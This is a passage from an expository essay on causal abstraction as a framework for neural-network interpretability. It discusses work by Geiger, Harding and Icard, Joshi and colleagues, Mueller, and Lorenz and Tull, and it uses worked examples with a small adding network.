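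Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) concede in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that knowing which algorithm a system implements isn't enough to predict what it will do after further learning. One also needs to know how it learns. The framework could in principle describe a training run, with the weights after each step as variables and the update rule as the mechanism, but none of the interpretability methods that Geiger and colleagues recast in its terms does this. Researchers have used causal abstraction in training, but as an objective that pushes a network towards a chosen algorithm.

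Some methods read a network without intervening on it. The logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the network's final output step to it, and lists the tokens that the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. In the framework's terms, this is a proposed value map from activations to ranked tokens. Like a probe, it can't show whether later layers use the information it finds. Gurnee and colleagues' lens is similar, and they based their claims about the model's reasoning on the swaps they made afterwards.

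Geiger and colleagues do recast LIME in the framework, although it doesn't use the network's internals. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on nearby inputs. They describe this as approximate abstraction by an algorithm with two variables, the input and the output, where the only interventions are changes to the input. They add that such methods provide no meaningful information about the causal structure between the two.

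### Does the variable mean what its label says?

When a coordinate passes every swap for S, the researcher learns its causal role, but the tests don't determine its label. Someone could call the adding network's coordinate M, the average of x and y, and write the algorithm as O = 2M + Z, and every test would give the same result. That relabelling is harmless, but the problem is more serious when two concepts coincide on all the tested inputs. A coordinate labelled "true" might instead track what most people believe. If every test sentence is either true and widely believed or false and widely rejected, no swap between them will distinguish the two concepts.

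Geiger, Harding and Icard start from three conditions for saying that something inside a system represents a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the property. They argue that a variable in an algorithm can meet all three, and that the matching part of a network inherits the variable's meaning, provided the inputs and outputs already have meanings.

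The coordinate a meets the first two conditions, since it always equals x + y and the output depends on it. The third is harder to show. We can force a to 8 on the input (1, 2, 3), which makes the network answer 11, but an error that the network makes by itself would be a better case. If a were 17 whenever x = y = 9, we could say that a represents x + y and misrepresents it there, or that the network correctly computes a slightly different function, which equals x + y everywhere except at (9, 9). The first description is only an approximate abstraction and the second is exact, so the strict theory favours the second, in which the network never makes a mistake about x + y.

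Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise this. They conclude that, for intermediate variables, error seems possible only if we may sometimes prefer a less accurate description to a more accurate one. They suggest reasons for this preference, such as simplicity, or a larger system treating the output as an error and correcting it. These reasons are sensible, but they come from outside the theory.

Some philosophers would require a system's states to represent something before it counts as computing. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" and Michael Rescorla, who holds that computational explanations, at least across much of cognitive science, are fundamentally about what a system's states represent. On this view, a network that adds numbers must have states that stand for numbers, as well as activations that change as a sum would. This requirement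 would limit which interventions count, perhaps to meaningful operations on parts that already represent something.

An example shows why such a limit is attractive. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, u = x + y and v = x + y + z, and outputs v. Because the output ignores u, it seems natural to say that the network computes the total in one step. But the hidden layer can also be described with the coordinates u and v − u, which hold x + y and z. These are (3, 3) on the base input (1, 2, 3) and (8, 6) on the source input (4, 4, 6). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (8, 3), which translates back to u = 8 and v = 11. The output is therefore 11, as the two-step model S = X + Y, O = S + Z predicts. The swap works for every pair of inputs because holding v − u fixed forces v to change along with u. If the researcher allows only rotations, no single direction passes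 this test for S.

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same structure and accept that it implements the two-step algorithm. They argue that the translation gives perfect control in terms people understand, and that it is hard to see what more one could want when explaining one fixed behaviour of one fixed system. They grant that the algorithm may still be a poor explanation. This tolerance has a cost. The more freely a researcher may re-describe a layer, the more algorithms will fit it, just as the network with u and v fits the two-step model only if she may go beyond rotations.

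They propose judging explanations by their predictions. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation (both pairs same, or both different) when the pictures are shapes or smiling and frowning faces. If she has learned a general algorithm, she should also be able to do this with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, the variable inside her represented at most sameness within some limited range of things. Testing the coordinate labelled "true" on sentences that are true but widely disbelieved would likewise distinguish its two readings.

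This answers the practical worry better than the philosophical one. Prediction can narrow the label we give a state, but it can't establish that the state is about anything, and Fodor's side would say that the account has replaced the original question with a different one. Geiger, Harding and Icard also leave open which coordinate changes to allow. They know of no variable in a pretrained language model that requires a non-linear one, and most work on language models assumes linear ones. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, recording a symbol's position in the size of the activation.

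### Other common languages

Joshi and colleagues propose a different shared vocabulary, based on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung is association, such as whether certain activations predict refusal. The next is intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The top rung is the counterfactual, which concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request it complied with. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

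Joshi and colleagues combine the ladder with causal representation learning, which studies when data are varied enough to recover the hidden causes behind them. The earlier point that separating two concepts takes examples in which only one changes belongs to this field. It can't be stated in terms of causal abstraction, because a researcher can know it before training a dictionary, and causal abstraction needs a dictionary to test. Joshi and colleagues also match tasks to the precision they require. A classifier still works if its coordinates are linear mixtures of the concepts. Steering needs a separate subspace for each group of related concepts, and editing a single fact needs each concept separated from the others.

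The ladder is weak as a common language because it sorts claims one at a time. It can classify the statement that a head is necessary for an answer, but it has no term for several parts jointly carrying out an algorithm, which is what causal abstraction defines. Its top rung, counterfactuals, also fits networks awkwardly. Anyone can test a counterfactual about an activation by rerunning a deterministic network on the same input with that activation changed. For example, the adding network would have answered 14.12 on (1, 2, 3) if h2 had been 10. Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but their caution applies to counterfactuals about concepts, such as what the model would have written if the request had been less polite. Nobody knows which change to the activations would make the request less polite and change nothing else.

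Aaron Mueller, a co-author of that paper, also led a 2024 survey, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, which organises interpretability by the kind of unit an effect passes through, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and by how researchers search for such units. The survey can therefore compare kinds of unit by how easily people can interpret them and how much computing the search takes. Causal abstraction does not provide such a comparison. Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of units open and treat each choice as a hypothesis that experiments may refute. However, knowing that an effect passes through a unit is not enough to know what the unit contributes, as h2 showed.

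Lorenz and Tull generalise causal abstraction itself. They argue that there are several closely related definitions and no agreement on which suits which situation, and they restate them in category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they compose. They treat a model as a set of questions that can be answered with it, along with the answers. The exact condition is then that translating between models before or after answering a question gives the same result.

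Lorenz and Tull then distinguish two easily confused kinds of abstraction. In an upward abstraction, the form in which researchers usually present causal abstraction, each specific intervention on the network has a counterpart in the algorithm, so "fix a at 8" becomes "fix S at 8". In a downward abstraction, each open question about the algorithm has a counterpart in the network, so "What is the output for a given S?" becomes "What is the output for a given a?", with no value specified. They argue that the downward form is more fundamental for many familiar definitions because it concerns the structure of the two models rather than particular values.

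Unlike Geiger and colleagues' version, theirs allows random mechanisms and low-level models that are quantum circuits. They take some first steps towards explaining such circuits in ordinary causal terms. Their condition that matches mechanism with mechanism is stronger than the usual one, but they leave open how often typical abstractions meet it. The ordinary exact condition is a special case, so a researcher can still state exact results in their language. But the contributions they list are definitions and theorems and don't include scores for imperfect matches, so a researcher who swaps activations in a language model and finds agreement 70% of the time still needs the graded condition to report that result.
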